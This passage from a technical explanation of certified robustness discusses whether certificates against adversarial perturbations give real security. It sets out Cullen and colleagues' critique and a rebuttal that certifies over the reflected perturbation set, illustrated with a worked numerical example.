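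Finally, an attack over multiples of C shows how much a better verifier could raise the certified scale. In the running example, it could raise the triangle relaxation's scale by at most 10%. If an attack succeeds inside the certified set, the code or the proof is wrong or, for random smoothing, the samples were unlucky.

### Are certificates worth anything for security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and that talk of guarantees can do harm. A certificate can protect a wrong answer, and their main point is that in a deployed system an attack may have caused that wrong answer, since adversarial examples can also have certificates. They conclude that a defender cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with the input, and that only the absence of a certificate gives the defender reliable information to act on.

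They also point out that an attacker can switch to another norm. The guarantee that remains can be smaller than one brightness step, as the conversion from l2 to l-infinity showed. The usual sets don't cover rotated images, backdoors planted during training or stolen models. An attacker who can see the certified radius also learns where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted users to see it. They worry that a company with a "guaranteed" model will neglect its other defences.

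A certificate covers only its stated set, but within that set it is worth more than the argument about tampering suggests. Suppose the system receives z = x + d, where the attacker chose d from C. Then x = z − d, which lies in z − C. If the system certifies its answer at z over the reflected set −C, every input in z − C, including x, has the same class as z. The system then knows that no change from C can have altered the answer, though it still doesn't know whether the answer is right or whether anyone changed the input. The reflection makes no difference for norm balls, but it matters for asymmetric sets. For example, if an attacker can only add content to a file, the system has to check all the smaller files from which the received one could have come.

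This also limits the certificates that adversarial examples can have. In the running example, the perturbation (0, 2.5) moves the input to (1, 2.5), where the margin is −0.5 and the classifier predicts the wrong class. That prediction can be certified for scales of the box below 0.31, but the perturbation has gauge 1.67, so the certificate does not cover the original input. The same holds for every successful attack, because a certificate over the reflected set cannot include x when x and the adversarial example are classified differently.

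Cullen and colleagues accept part of this and agree that the prediction cannot change if the attacker is known to stay within the certified bound. Whether anyone can know that is still disputed, and no proof about the network can settle it, because it depends on what attackers can change in a file, a form or a photograph. They also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answer that the false confidence it creates may outweigh the benefit. That is plausible, but they do not measure how users interpret certificates, and they call for research on the question themselves.
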